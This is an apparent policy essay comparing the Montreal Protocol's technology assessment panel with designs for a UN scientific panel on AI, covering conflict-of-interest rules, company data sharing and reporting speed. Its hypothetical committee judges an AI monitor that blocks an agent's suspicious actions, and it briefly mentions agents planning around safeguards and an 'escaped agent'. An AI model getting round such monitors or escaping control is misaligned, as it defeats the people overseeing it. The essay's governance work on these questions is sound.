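The two questions are harder to separate for AI than for refrigerants such as propane, which can leak but cannot work out how to get past a valve. When the UN Scientific Panel on AI announced its first brief, it said it was unclear whether today's safeguards would still work once agents could understand them and plan around them. Anyone judging an AI safeguard therefore has to make assumptions about what future models will be able to do.

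A safeguards committee could handle this by attaching conditions to its answers. It could report which models a method worked against, in which tests and on what date, and leave forecasts of future abilities to other experts. TEAP did something similar in 1989, when it said that foam makers could nearly stop using CFCs by 1995 if new chemicals arrived in time. A conditional answer is less satisfying than a yes or no, but it is easier to check and less likely to mislead governments when the next model comes out.

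### TEAP answers governments that have binding duties

Growers can lose their exemption for methyl bromide when TEAP finds that they have an alternative, so companies and governments have good reason to give TEAP evidence and challenge its conclusions. The UN AI panel, by contrast, presents its annual report at a conference where no government has to act on it. In addition, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance, according to a UN estimate cited in the panel's preliminary report.

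A panel can have influence without such duties. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of the UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. The committee cannot set standards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies use its findings when they write theirs. To have influence in this way, the UN AI panel needs at least one regulator that relies on its work, and the EU's AI Office could be that regulator.

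Radiation may be too easy a comparison. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that radiation science is fairly stable and that the committee avoids the economic benefits of the technology. An assessment of world agriculture finished in 2008 is a less encouraging precedent. According to Velasco and colleagues, more than 400 experts worked on it and criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia then rejected the assessment.

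Binding duties also give a panel's unwelcome answers more serious consequences, so the panel receives pressure as well as evidence. The methyl bromide committee had more influence than the UN AI panel has, but it also faced a government that was considering leaving the treaty.

### What TEAP's rules would do to a committee on AI safeguards

Suppose a committee of 20 experts has to judge whether a type of monitor works. The monitor is a second AI model that watches an agent and blocks suspicious actions. Five members work for frontier developers, a smaller share than manufacturers have on TEAP's refrigeration committee.

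Under TEAP's rules, a job at a developer does not exclude anyone automatically. The result depends on what each member does there, what else she owns and what she is free to disclose. The five members might fare like this:

| Member | What the rules require | Join the discussion? | Help decide? | Answer questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who works on speech recognition and owns no shares | She declares her job, and the co-chairs find no conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
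| The designer of her company's monitor | Partial recusal under paragraph 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| An engineer with a patent on a rival method | Full recusal under paragraph 20 | No | No | Yes, if the committee asks (paragraph 21) |
| A researcher on a secret project to test such monitors on an unreleased model | She withholds the project under paragraph 10, and paragraph 11 excludes her | No | No | Unclear |
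| A researcher who is helping his employer with a court case about an escaped agent | He withholds this work under paragraph 10, and paragraph 11 excludes him | No | No | Unclear |

So 17 of the 20 members could discuss the monitor, and 16 could approve the text. None of the other four could block a consensus. The monitor's designer could take part in the discussion but not the decision, and the rules don't specify whether the minority views in the report would include the designer's objections.

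The committee's co-chairs would try to settle the matter with the designer and the patent holder, and then rule on them. The co-chairs have a lot of discretion, and might reasonably exclude the designer from the discussion too, or let her present her test data and then leave. The designer and the patent holder could each appeal to TEAP. The two researchers who withhold information have to leave without any ruling.

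The committee would lose little of what the designer can contribute, because she can still explain how her monitor works. It could also ask the patent holder for facts, but she could not volunteer anything or correct a mistake that nobody asked her about.

The bigger loss is what the two researchers know. One knows whether such monitors work against an agent more capable than any on the market, and the other knows how such a monitor failed outside a laboratory. Without them, the committee's report could be accurate about last year's models but wrong about the next ones.

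Letting them stay would recover only some of this, because their employers could still forbid them to mention the results. They could ask good questions and object to bad arguments, but they could also steer the text towards their employers' interests, and the other panel members would not know enough to notice. Excluding them from the decision is sensible, but the case for excluding them from the whole discussion is weaker.

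Nobody on the refrigeration committee withheld information under paragraph 10, but members of an AI committee would probably do so often, because developers usually have unreleased models and the people who work on those models know the most about current safeguards. The rule would therefore tend to remove the best-informed company experts.

Other bodies have softened this. An IPBES author can disclose a secret project in confidence to a committee that decides on conflicts of interest. Officers of the Convention on Biological Diversity may, on certain conditions, appoint experts with a potential conflict if they cannot otherwise find all the expertise a group needs. TEAP's paragraph 11 makes no such exception.

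A committee could also invite a developer's head of testing to present in person, as TEAP can do with outsiders. This would avoid the conflict of interest, but the presenter would share only what the company had approved.

### What published designs for an AI panel propose

Researchers have proposed several designs for an AI panel, and none of those compared here is modeled on TEAP. Pouget and colleagues, in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued that no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to every government. They therefore proposed two reports. Governments would help write a broad one at the UN over several years, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, which would be hosted outside the UN.

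*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) favors a single body with several layers. Four working groups would supply the material, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the main report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it. The UN University brief by Velasco and colleagues offers general principles rather than a structure.

| Proposal | Company data | Conflicts of interest | Speed |
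|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues | Trusted intermediaries collect it and remove sensitive details | Independent academics control the yearly report | Yearly for advanced AI, several years for the UN report |
| Morse and colleagues | Companies share what they choose through an advisory council | No current industry or government ties on the main committee, and limited ties in working groups | Working-group reports every six months, with others as needed |
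| Velasco and colleagues | Panels should use private-sector knowledge | Panels should avoid conflicts, but the brief gives no rules | Yearly reports, perhaps with shorter ones on single issues |

The most developed proposal for getting data from companies is to use an intermediary. Pouget and colleagues thought government AI safety institutes could fill this role, and that reporting requirements or protection from legal penalties might encourage companies to give accurate information. One participant in their workshop said companies were interested.

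An intermediary can protect companies by publishing only totals, but this works less well when an industry has few companies. A total for four frontier developers would reveal much more than the total for about 35 methyl bromide suppliers did, because each developer could subtract its own figure and make a good guess about the rest. An intermediary for AI might have to publish judgements instead, such as whether a safeguard met a standard at every company it examined.

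National bodies could do similar work. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* discusses a system in which countries assess their own AI risks and report to the UN, as they already do for epidemics and nuclear safety. The article warns that such reports vary in quality and can arrive late. For AI, the most important report would have to come from the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members.

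To limit conflicts of interest, Morse and colleagues would bar current employees of companies and governments from the main committee but admit former ones. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three with ties to industry or civil society. Under that limit, the imaginary committee on monitors would have to drop at least two of its five developer employees. Morse and colleagues do not specify what the remaining three could do when the group discussed their employers' products.

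The proposed industry council would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. It could add a footnote to the main report only if its members agreed unanimously. This rule would keep one company from using the report to promote itself, but it would also keep the footnotes from recording disagreements between companies, which are often what a panel most needs to hear.

Morse and colleagues had more new ideas for speeding up the work. Working groups would publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them, without waiting for the main committee. Individual governments could add a dissenting footnote to the yearly report, but changing its text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of 40 votes, so no government could block a sentence on its own, which is possible at IPBES.

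The UN did not closely follow any of these designs. Its panel writes a yearly report that does not need government approval, much like the independent report that Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep outside the UN. The International AI Safety Report has also continued, so there are now two independent reports, but nobody has set up the slower report that governments would help write.

No proposal from 2026 appears to draw on TEAP. The closest in substance is the July proposal on conflicts of interest by Tucker and colleagues, which takes its examples from medicine and climate science, including the World Health Organization's practice of disclosing experts' interests before meetings. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* looked to the IPCC and aviation, and its report warned that developers would have strong incentives to present their systems' risks conservatively.

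This neglect of TEAP is odd, because the panel has dealt with company experts' conflicts of interest for decades. Velasco and colleagues wrote that earlier panels dealt mainly with academic or public-sector science and had not fully confronted how to use private-sector expertise while managing conflicts of interest. They mentioned the Montreal Protocol only as one of several treaties with expert bodies.

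This may be partly because a fairly small group of people has shaped the debate. Robert Trager worked on both the Carnegie and Oxford papers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the Carnegie paper's many authors, now chairs the EU panel. Lucia Velasco headed AI policy at the UN's digital office when she co-wrote the UN University brief. They know AI policy well, but someone who had run a TEAP committee would probably have asked earlier what a member with a secret project is allowed to do.
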